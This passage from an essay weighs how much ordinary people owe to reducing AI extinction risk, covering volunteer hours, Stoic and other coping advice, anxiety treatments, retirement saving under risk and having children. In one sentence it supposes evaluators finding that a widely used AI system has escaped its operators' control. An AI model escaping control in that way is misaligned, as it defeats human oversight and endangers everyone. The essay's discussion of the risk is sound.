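So at 50 percent, the middle position asks too little of anyone who can do something effective. They should spend far more than two hours a month on the problem, perhaps even take a year away from their job, and above all press their government to organise everyone else. People who can find nothing effective to do may keep their ordinary lives, but they should keep looking. At Hubinger's 10 percent, how much a person should do depends mainly on how much they could achieve. The middle position is best understood as a view about ordinary people who think the risk is real but fairly small.

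### Why do anything at all?

Someone who doubts that letters work will object from the opposite side. If her effort achieves little and the subject makes her miserable, she may think it sensible to forget about it.

This objection weakens some grounds for a duty more than others. Complicity was already a weak ground for someone who only uses a chatbot, and the duty to prevent harm at little sacrifice may be a reason for her to support another cause instead. But as a citizen she still owes it to others to help bring these decisions under public control, and she still shares an obligation to press for measures that nearly everyone accepts. If she is a parent, she also shouldn't leave all of this to other parents. These duties hold even if her own letter doesn't change the result, as long as the effort has some chance of success.

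Doing a little regularly also has a practical advantage. Most months, nothing a member of the public does about AI will matter much, but occasionally a committee will be about to vote or a legislator will be undecided, and a call will matter more than usual. Someone who has followed the subject lightly for a year will know whom to call and what to ask for, while people who have ignored it will probably hear about the vote after it's over.

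Worry does real harm, and that harm should count in deciding how much to ask of people. But a person can act, by writing a letter for example, without being afraid or reading another forecast. If even that makes her ill, she has an excuse, just as a man with a bad back has an excuse for not helping to lift a car.

### Why some people should work on it full time

Singer's argument seems to imply that everyone should work full time against the greatest danger. If everyone did, nobody would grow food, treat the sick or drive buses, and people would soon go hungry. Singer noticed a smaller version of this problem. If everyone gave the refugees as much as they could, the refugees would get more than they could use, and some of the sacrifice would be wasted. He answered that people don't all give at once, so those who give later can see how much others have given and adjust.

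For the same reason, full-time work on AI is right for some people but wrong for most. One in a thousand American workers is about 160,000 people, far more than the field could employ in 2026. The first few thousand can each do a lot of good if they are well suited to the work. As more people join, each contributes less to the field, and losing another nurse or teacher does more harm elsewhere.

Skills are only part of what makes someone suited to working on AI risk. Position matters too, since a Senate aide with no technical training may be able to get a sentence into a bill that engineers couldn't. Temperament matters just as much, because people can spend years on the work without learning whether they helped. Someone who checks the news for signs of doom at midnight is likely to do the work badly and suffer for it, however clever she is. A calmer person who enjoys the problems may hardly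 regard the work as a sacrifice.

Talent brings extra duties, which may seem unfair. *Fair Morality* (1991), Murphy's doctoral dissertation, argues for a "principle of equal demands", and a gifted programmer could complain that more is demanded of her than of her brother, who can't code. But in Finley's rescue cases, what each person ought to do depends partly on ability, so a strong swimmer who can easily save two children should save two, even if the swimmer beside her can manage only one. The programmer therefore has to consider the work seriously even though her brother doesn't.

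She may still have good reason to refuse a particular job. The philosopher Bernard Williams (1973) imagined George, a chemist who objects to chemical and biological weapons. A laboratory that develops them offers him a job, and if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will work on the weapons more eagerly. Williams thought it absurd to say that George simply has to accept. Someone who thinks a leading AI company is reckless faces much the same choice when that company offers her a safety job. Some philosophers also think people are entitled to choose the general course of their lives, even when another career would do more good and require no greater sacrifice.

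### Competing causes

The bus driver could also give her time to a food bank, animal welfare or the prevention of nuclear war, and there are good arguments for each. The middle position doesn't require her to put AI first. If she already spends ten hours a week at a hospice, it may require only that she understand the risk and take it into account when she votes.

Suppose that she has no such commitment and is choosing between AI and malaria. She could drive for an extra 24 hours a year at $25 an hour after tax and give the $600 to the malaria charity, which would save about an eighth of a life. Now suppose that a million people each choose between doing this and spending the 24 hours on a campaign about AI. If the risk is 3 percent, the campaign would do as much good as the donations by removing one two-thousandth of it. Removing 1 percent of the risk would do twenty times as much good as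 the donations, but if the campaign were 100,000 times less effective than that, the donations would do 5,000 times as much good as the campaign.

These figures are too uncertain to settle the matter, but she doesn't have to give her money and her time to the same cause. Malaria charities mostly need money, while politicians listen to constituents who write or show up. She could give her money to malaria and her two hours a month to AI. She has reason to doubt her motives only if she brings up each cause whenever someone asks about the other.

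### Two hours a month

Two hours a month is 24 hours a year, or about four minutes a day. For a person who is awake 16 hours a day, that is about 0.4 percent of her waking time. She could spend one of the two hours reading and the other writing to a representative or attending a meeting. Once she knows the basic arguments, she will get more from reading about what her legislators are about to decide than from reading another expert's estimate of the risk. She doesn't have to spread the hours evenly. Three eight-hour days in the month before an important vote would probably achieve more than twelve monthly letters to the same congressman.

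The right amount differs greatly between people.

| | Hours a year | Share of waking time | Best use of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse with two small children | 4 | 0.07% | A call or letter every few months, when something is about to happen |
| Bus driver | 24 | 0.4% | Letters, meetings, and a resolution at her union |
| Retired lawyer | 400 | 7% | Reading bills, commenting on proposed rules, and advising a campaign group |
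| Machine-learning graduate, if she takes it up as a career | 1,900 | 33% | Testing AI systems or researching how to control them |

The nurse gives the least time because giving up an hour is hardest for her. After her shifts and the children's bedtime, she may have five free hours a week, and two hours a month would take about a tenth of them. She also spends her working life looking after other people. Four hours a year is still more than ten times the 22 minutes that would be her fair share if everyone helped.

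The lawyer could easily spare a day a week, and he can do things that most volunteers can't, such as explaining to a legislator why the definition of superintelligence in a bill might cover products already on sale. If he spent forty years looking after his own interests, he has less excuse than the nurse for refusing. But he may prefer to represent tenants facing eviction, and under the middle position he has no reason to feel guilty about that as long as he has considered both.

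The graduate should test whether the work suits her before committing the rest of her life to it. She could spend ten weekends on a small research project, show it to people in the field and ask them frankly whether she is any good. If she is, and she enjoys it, she has a strong reason to apply for jobs. If she isn't, or if nobody hires her, she can do work that suits her better and give the same 24 hours as the bus driver, without having failed in a duty.

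A budget like this is useful for planning, but it doesn't mark where duty ends. Scheffler considered and rejected a "protected zone", in which a person would do as much good as possible for half the time and whatever she liked for the rest. He thought this would divide her into a perfect altruist and a perfect egoist. Suppose the bus driver has finished her 24 hours by November, and a legislator's office then asks her to speak at a hearing the following week. She can refuse if she is needed at home, but it would be odd to refuse because she has used up her hours.

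### Principled or merely comfortable?

The middle position lets people keep nearly everything they already have, which is a good reason to distrust it. Someone who earns a comfortable living and likes her weekends will be quick to accept an argument that she may keep both. Some philosophers suspect that people who argue for such permissions are defending their own privileges. The position may still be right even if people have a selfish motive for believing it, but those who hold it should check why they do.

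A person can test her view of how much people should do about AI risk by checking her diary. If she thinks people should give two hours a month and she hasn't given any since spring, she states the view but doesn't act on it. She can also apply her reasoning to other people. If she says she has done enough because she has a family and a demanding job, she can ask whether she would accept that reason from an AI company's chief executive who also has a family and a demanding job.

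A better test is to write down in advance what would make her do more, and what more she would do. She might decide to double her hours if Congress schedules a vote on AI safety, and to look for a job in the field if outside evaluators find that a widely used system has escaped its operators' control. She should also write down what would make her do less, because someone who would never reduce her efforts isn't responding to the evidence either. The bus driver has already decided that she would reconsider her job if her estimate of the risk passed 20 percent. If it reaches 25 percent and she then thinks the limit should have been 40, she was probably defending her comfort.

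## Ways of living with the risk

Someone who spends two hours a month on AI still has to live with what she knows for nearly five hundred other waking hours. Writers have offered plenty of advice on how to do that, some of it much older than AI. Whether the advice is good depends on how high the risk is, because what suits a person facing a 3 percent risk can be bad for someone who expects to die within ten years.

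### C. S. Lewis and the bomb

C. S. Lewis wrote *On Living in an Atomic Age* (1948) for people frightened of nuclear weapons. He told them that they would all have died anyway, many of them painfully, and that scientists had only added one more danger to a world that already had cancer and car accidents. If the bomb came, he wanted people to be doing "sensible and human things", such as teaching, bathing the children or playing darts with friends.

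This works as advice about one's own death at almost any level of risk, because thinking about bombs during a game of darts won't make anyone live longer.

Lewis saw that the end of civilisation was a different matter, but his answer to it is weaker. He argued that humanity will end with or without the bomb, because the stars will eventually burn out. He wrote that passengers on a sinking ship would still want to know that the boiler might explode, but would be less upset than people who had expected to reach port. A commenter on an online copy of the essay objects that it matters a good deal if humanity dies out thousands or millions of times sooner. That seems right, since doctors don't let a child die because everyone dies eventually. Lewis went on to argue that nature isn't all there is, which will comfort only readers who share something like his Christianity.

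Lewis's readers could also do very little about the danger. Only the United States had atomic bombs in 1948, and British readers couldn't vote there. Julia Wise finds the passage about darts useful, but writes in *Raising children on the eve of AI* that it doesn't do justice to trying hard to prevent such a future. Writing to a congressman is as sensible and human as playing darts, so Lewis's advice leaves room for it. But it would be bad advice for an engineer or a Senate aide who took it as permission to carry on as before.

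The end of the essay gets less attention but may be more useful. Lewis thought that survival, even of the whole species, was worth having only if it could be achieved by "honourable and merciful means". Someone tempted to threaten an engineer, or to neglect her children for the cause, needs that advice more than the advice to keep playing darts.

### What is up to us

The Stoic Epictetus offered a more general remedy. *The Handbook (Encheiridion) of Epictetus* divides everything into what is up to us, such as our opinions and desires, and what isn't, such as our bodies, property and reputation. He argues that a person who wants only what is up to her can't be disappointed. He applies this even to family, and advises anyone who kisses a child to remember that the child is mortal, so that they won't be disturbed if the child dies.

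This advice doesn't depend on the odds. Epictetus would consider an AI catastrophe neither good nor bad because it is outside our control, whether its probability were 1 percent or 99 percent. Few parents could believe that their child's death would be neither good nor bad, and many wouldn't want to.

Stoicism can also sound like advice to do nothing. Epictetus says that a person can be unconquerable by entering only contests she has the power to win, which would rule out nearly all politics. Philosophy Now suggests that Stoicism suited people in the Roman Empire because the empire was too vast for most civic action to affect. Climate activists have had the same argument. In Epoché Magazine, *Stand Up Don't Be a Stoic* argues against Epictetus as a guide in a collective crisis. Its author was sitting among Extinction Rebellion protesters outside Parliament at the time. A reply in the same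 magazine, *Stoics Are Already Standing Up*, says that this misreads Epictetus and that he wouldn't have ignored climate breakdown.

His longer works support this reply well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his comparison with ball players, who know the ball is worthless but chase it as hard as they can because they care about playing well. He also thought that a parent who stays at the bedside of a very sick child acts more naturally than one who runs away to weep. On this reading, the bus driver can work hard on her letter and send it at the right moment without making her happiness depend on the answer.

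That is a good attitude to a risk she can affect only slightly, and she can adopt it without believing that her daughter's death wouldn't matter. It suits her less well when she is choosing what to do, because a player who cares only about playing well has no obvious reason to ask whether she is in the right game, and a campaigner ought to ask whether her campaign works.

### Advice from people who expect the worst

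Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, thinks that AI will almost certainly kill everyone unless people stop its development. Journalists often ask him how he copes. Yudkowsky, in *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, an essay from late 2025, gives three answers:

- He refuses the part of the man whom the end of the world drives mad. He is a novelist as well as a researcher, and he regards that character as a cliché.
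- He doesn't make the end of the world about himself. He thinks President Truman was right to be angry with Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the building of the atomic bomb and came to Truman full of remorse, because the bomb mattered more than Oppenheimer's feelings about it.
- He decides to stay sane. He compares this to getting out of bed by picturing himself doing it and letting the picture turn into movement. In the same way, he avoids picturing himself falling apart when bad news comes, in case the picture becomes a plan.

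Yudkowsky expects almost nobody to be able to copy him, and says that people whose trouble comes from brain chemistry may need medication. His second answer, not to make the danger about oneself, is probably useful to the most people, and it applies whether the risk is 3 percent or 99 percent. The student's nights of reading have helped nobody else, so they have been mostly about the student. The third answer, to decide to be calm, could harm someone who tries it, fails, and concludes that he is weak as well as frightened.

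A commenter, apparently the writer Kaj Sotala, replied that people need to know what to do, as well as which obviously crazy behaviour to avoid. Suppose a man's life has made sense to him because he hoped to leave something behind. If nothing will last, he no longer knows what a reasonable person in his position would do. Someone answered that staying still and dying quietly is already a better plan than going mad, and that anyone can switch to a better plan when they think of one. That is true, but it won't get the student to apply for jobs. Most readers have an easier problem than this man, because if the risk is 3 percent, or even 10, the sensible plan is still mostly the one they had before.

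Ruby Bloom, who helps run the forum LessWrong, published a guide in 2025 that compares living with AI risk to loving someone with a terminal illness who has a few years left, except that everyone has the illness, including Bloom and his baby daughter. He put the chance of a good outcome at perhaps 3 to 5 percent. He won't comfort himself by believing something more hopeful or by avoiding the subject. He lets the grief stay and gets on with meals, music and time with his child, because people can feel more than one thing at once and fighting a feeling tends to make it worse. He also keeps working on the problem in case he is wrong about the odds.

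Bloom noticed that uncertainty can be harder to bear than bad news, and he felt tempted to raise his estimate of doom just to settle the question. He also warns that depressed people make gloomier predictions about everything, which is a good reason not to revise an estimate while feeling low.

The comparison with terminal illness fits poorly at lower odds. A person facing a 3 percent risk is more like someone whose cancer treatment seems to have worked, and who should keep her job and her pension. Doctors also base a prognosis on thousands of earlier patients, whereas nobody has watched other civilisations build superintelligence. And a patient who outlives her prognosis learns that it was wrong, while someone who expects doom can keep postponing the date. To address this, Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, proposes reconsidering the focus on doom if 2028 feels much like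 2025 did. So much had happened in AI by late 2026 that this looked unlikely, but fixing a date in advance is still a sound idea.

Bloom thinks nearly everyone looks at the danger too little, and he chooses to look too much, knowing it will probably hurt him. Neither an anxious reader nor the student should do the same.

The essay in Tangle is by a writer who grew up with a parent preoccupied by doom. It opens on a beautiful day in London, where the writer has just put away their phone and has a tight throat after six months of warnings about AI on social media. The writer had accepted this fear as a necessary part of staying informed about what might be a matter of life and death.

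People can be drawn to that attitude at almost any odds, because it assumes only that the danger is credible. But an ordinary person can stay informed with a few evenings' reading, which is a much smaller burden. The advice in the essay's subtitle, to turn back to the life in front of you, is good for someone standing in a park full of children. It is less useful to a man who is out of work and lives alone, and so is Lewis's example of darts with friends, because he may first need a job or some company.

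### Why therapists shouldn't argue about AI

Epictetus wrote that people are disturbed by their judgements about things, not by the things themselves. The *Broadview Introduction to Philosophy* calls his views a touchstone of modern self-help psychology, and a standard method of cognitive therapy rests on the same idea. A therapist asks a patient to write down a frightening belief, list the evidence for and against it, and replace it with a more realistic one. If the patient is still afraid, the therapist may ask her what the worst outcome would be and how she would cope with it.

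The method works partly because most worries are wrong. Lucas LaFreniere and Michelle Newman (2020) asked 29 people with generalised anxiety disorder to record their worries for ten days and then check what happened. About 91 percent of the testable predictions didn't come true, and participants who found more of their worries to be false improved more in treatment.

This approach is poorly suited to fear of an AI catastrophe. The therapist can't show that a 10 percent estimate is mistaken when well-informed people hold it. The student can't test it by waiting ten days either, as LaFreniere and Newman's patients did. Asking how he would cope with the worst outcome doesn't help when the worst outcome is that everyone dies. The student would probably also win the argument, as he does with his friends, and go home more convinced. If the therapist did persuade him that the idea was silly, he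 would lose his awareness of the risk as well as his fear.

A therapist can still dispute beliefs that go beyond the estimate, such as the conclusion that applying for jobs is pointless. The student may also half believe that something terrible will happen if he stops checking the news.

### Methods that leave the estimate alone

Nobody seems to have published a trial of a treatment for fear of AI. But several methods have worked reasonably well for other worries, and they don't require anyone to decide whether the threat is real.

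Scheduled worry time is the simplest method. The person picks half an hour a day, always in the same place and well before bedtime. When a worry comes up at any other time, she notes it, puts it off until then and returns to what she was doing. During the half hour, she can worry as much as she likes or try to solve the problem. Sarah Kate McGowan and Evelyn Behar (2013) randomly assigned 53 heavy worriers either to do this for two weeks or to let their worries come without avoiding them. Those with a worry period ended up with less worry, anxiety and insomnia than the others, though not less depression. The trial was small and short, but the method is free and easy to stop.

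Acceptance and commitment therapy is closer to Bloom's approach, and he drew on it. Patients practise noticing a frightening thought as a thought, without arguing with it or obeying it, and then do something that matters to them while still afraid. Sarah Hayes-Skelton and colleagues (2013) compared a related treatment with relaxation training in 81 people with generalised anxiety disorder. Both groups improved greatly, by about the same amount. Acceptance therefore has no clear advantage for ordinary worries, and people who would rather learn to relax can do that.

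Cancer survivors are a better comparison, because their fear may well be accurate. Phyllis Butow and colleagues (2017) studied 222 people who had finished treatment and were very afraid that the cancer would return. The researchers randomly assigned each person to five sessions of either a therapy called ConquerFear or relaxation training. The ConquerFear therapists taught patients to control where their attention went, live with uncertainty and pursue what they valued, without telling them that they were safe. They also helped patients settle on a sensible amount of checking, which meant going to the recommended scans without examining themselves every night. Fear fell more in the ConquerFear group, and the difference remained six months later.

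People worried about AI have no doctor to tell them how often to check the news, so they have to set their own limit, such as an hour of reading a month. For those whose fear has become a compulsion, Bloom suggests exposure and response prevention, a well-established treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder. They would read an alarming headline and then not look up the latest forecasts, until they found that the urge passed by itself.

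Evidence about cutting down on news is less direct. Before the 2018 midterm elections, Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020) paid randomly chosen American Facebook users to leave the site for four weeks. Those users became slightly happier, by about 0.09 standard deviations, and knew less about current events. So the Tangle writer was right that staying informed makes people less happy, but the effect seems small for the average person. It is probably larger for people who read warnings about extinction late at night, and they can avoid most of it by reading one good summary during the day.

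### Should anyone stop saving for retirement?

*Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Nate Soares has a retirement account from his time at Google but hasn't paid into it for a decade. Soares puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within ten years above 50 percent. According to the headline, he stopped saving because he is "so sure" that everyone will die, but he also said he doesn't think extinction is inevitable and does everything he can to stop it.

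Converting the risk into a discount rate helps show who else should do the same. A discount rate is the rate at which a benefit loses value for each year a person has to wait for it. A pension is useless to someone who is dead, so a yearly chance of extinction lowers its value much as a lower interest rate would. If the danger is the same every year, and *S* is the chance that humanity survives for *T* years, the discount rate is −ln(*S*) ÷ *T*, where ln is the natural logarithm.

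For a 10 percent chance of extinction in ten years:

−ln(0.9) ÷ 10 = 0.0105, or about 1.05 percentage points a year

For a 30 percent chance over thirty years:

−ln(0.7) ÷ 30 = 0.0119, or about 1.2 percentage points a year

Someone whose investments earn 5 percent a year after inflation should therefore plan as if the return were about 4 percent. That loss matters, but people lose similar amounts to high fund charges and still save into pensions.

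The table shows how much $1,000 would be worth if a 40-year-old invested it at 5 percent until she is 70. Without any risk from AI, it would grow to about $4,320. The last column is this amount multiplied by the chance that humanity survives those 30 years, assuming the yearly risk stays the same.

| Chance of extinction | Added to the discount rate | Chance that humanity survives 30 years | Average value of $1,000 at age 70 |
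|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 percent by 2100 (superforecasters) | 0.005 points | 99.9% | $4,315 |
| 10 percent in ten years (Hubinger) | 1.05 points | 73% | $3,150 |
| 30 percent in thirty years | 1.2 points | 70% | $3,025 |
| 39 percent in ten years | 4.9 points | 23% | $1,000 |
| 50 percent in ten years | 6.9 points | 12.5% | $540 |

Even on Hubinger's estimate, each dollar she saves is worth about three dollars on average. She also has roughly a one in five chance of dying of something else before 70, and hardly anyone treats that as a reason not to save.

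If the risk is above about 39 percent in ten years, a dollar saved is worth less on average than a dollar spent now. Even then she may have reason to save a little, because she will need the money more when she is old. Social Security replaces roughly 40 percent of a typical American's earnings. If an extra dollar does two and a half times as much for someone living on that income as it does for her now, she should stop saving altogether only if the risk is above about 55 percent in ten years and stays that high for decades. Soares's estimate may well be above that threshold, which is lower for him because he already has savings, so his decision makes sense if his estimate is reasonable.

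These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the danger continues. Someone who thinks the next ten years carry a 50 percent risk, but that humanity will be safe if it survives them, has an even chance of needing a pension and so should save for one.

Between these extremes, people can save less without stopping. *How much money should we be saving for retirement* suggests a rule of thumb, which is to estimate the chance that AI won't have transformed the world by the time you retire and save that percentage of what you would otherwise have saved. Someone who accepts Hubinger's estimate and worries only about extinction would save $365 a month instead of $500. Economists' usual models give a similar answer, though people who dread poverty in old age should cut by less. At a 3 percent risk, the bus driver would save $485 instead of $500, a change too small to be worth making.

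The rule is harder to defend when it counts good outcomes as reasons not to save. Elon Musk has predicted that AI will make everyone so rich that they won't need to save for retirement. Schrager (2026), in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, is also optimistic about AI, but doubts that it can suspend the basic laws of economics. The economist Olivia Mitchell calls Musk's advice risky in the Pension Research Council's *Why Optimism Isn't a Retirement Strategy*. *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI* says that people in their thirties or younger will usually do better to spend a dollar now than after 2050. A reader replied that if money still has any value by then, investments may have grown enormously and there may be far better things to buy. Nobody knows who is right, but people who save will be all right in more of these futures than people who don't.

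A person who stops saving can start again later, but the delay costs her more than the contributions she misses. Suppose she plans to save $6,000 a year from age 40 to 70 and earns 5 percent a year. If she skips the first five years to see what happens with AI, she misses a sixth of her contributions but loses 28 percent of the final sum, because the earliest contributions have the longest time to grow.

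Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, recommends saving nearly as much as usual, even though he thinks catastrophe is very likely. He points out that Americans can usually withdraw retirement money early by paying income tax and a 10 percent penalty, though some employers' plans make people wait until they leave the job. He also warns against running up debts and expecting never to have to repay them. He thinks living as if there were no tomorrow can be fun for a week or a month but soon feels empty, and that being unprepared for the future gives people one more thing to dread. People may also lose their jobs to AI long before it threatens their lives, which is a reason to have more savings.

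Some people prepare for disaster by buying supplies. Walker (2026), in *The internet's latest obsession*, distinguishes ordinary readiness for an emergency from stocking up for months of collapse. A few days' food and water would help in a blackout, including one that hackers caused using AI, but even a large stockpile would not help against extinction.

### Whether to have children

Jeff Kaufman works on detecting new pathogens and expects AI to seriously change the world within two to five years. He plans for this at work, but writes in *Personal AI Planning* that he has mostly ignored it at home. He saves for retirement, books dance gigs a year ahead, and is raising his children for essentially the world of the recent past. He admits that from one point of view this makes no sense. But he already has children, and they will need to read and make friends in almost any future that includes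 them. People still deciding whether to have a child face a harder question.

If AI carried a 10 percent risk of extinction every decade, indefinitely, a child born now who would otherwise live to 80 would live 54 years on average. That is a terrible loss, but 54 years is also about the life expectancy of an American born in 1920, and few people think parents did wrong by having children then. If the risk were 50 percent every decade, the average would fall to about 14 years. At the bus driver's 3 percent, it would stay close to 80.

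So on most estimates, the risk of extinction is a weak reason not to have a child. On the highest estimates, the answer depends on whether it is good to start a life that will probably be short. Mowshowitz thinks it is, and says he would much rather exist for a while than never exist. Others think parents shouldn't knowingly take such a chance on someone else's behalf, because a child who dies at 14 loses nearly everything, while one who is never born misses nothing. Philosophers have disagreed about this for decades. The calculation also leaves out futures that a child might survive but hate, such as a permanent dictatorship. People who think such futures are likely have a stronger reason to hesitate.

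*Maybe AI risk shouldn't affect your life plan all that much* notes that many young people mention climate change when asked about having children, although climate change is very unlikely to end the world. It suggests that people can let an apocalyptic mood affect their long-term plans without checking the odds. A person can test for this by asking herself whether she would want a child if the risk from AI were zero. If she still wouldn't, AI isn't the reason, and she doesn't need a reason not to want a child.

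Waiting to see what happens with AI before having children is also a decision, and its consequences depend on age. A woman of 27 can wait five years and lose little. A woman of 38 who waits that long might lose the chance altogether, and the experts might be no closer to agreement. She can make up five years of missed pension payments by working longer, but she can't recover those years of fertility.

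### What to tell them

Mowshowitz wouldn't hide the risk from his children, just as he wouldn't hide the risk of nuclear war. But he doesn't think it helps a child to hear that she may not get to grow up. She can't do anything with the information, and a seven-year-old can't tell a 3 percent chance from a certainty.

Children also pick up fear that nobody has explained to them. Thalia Eley and colleagues (2015) studied Swedish twins and their teenage children to separate the effect of shared genes from that of living with an anxious parent. They found that anxiety passed from parents to children mainly through family life. Anxious teenagers might also partly explain the link by making their parents anxious. Still, a parent who reads forecasts about AI at the dinner table has reason to stop, even if she never mentions them.

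When a child asks, it is best to find out first what she has heard, because she may be worried about a robot in a film. A parent who puts the risk at a few percent could tell a seven-year-old that some people think very clever computers might become dangerous one day, that lots of grown-ups are working to stop that, and that it isn't her job to fix it. All of this is true, and it is more convincing if the parent has written to somebody about the risk. Promising that nothing bad will ever happen is riskier, because the child will eventually meet someone who says otherwise.

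A fifteen-year-old has probably seen the warnings already and may know more about AI than her parents do. She can understand how much experts disagree, and she will notice if her parents change the subject. They can tell her what they think the odds are and that they are still saving for her college.
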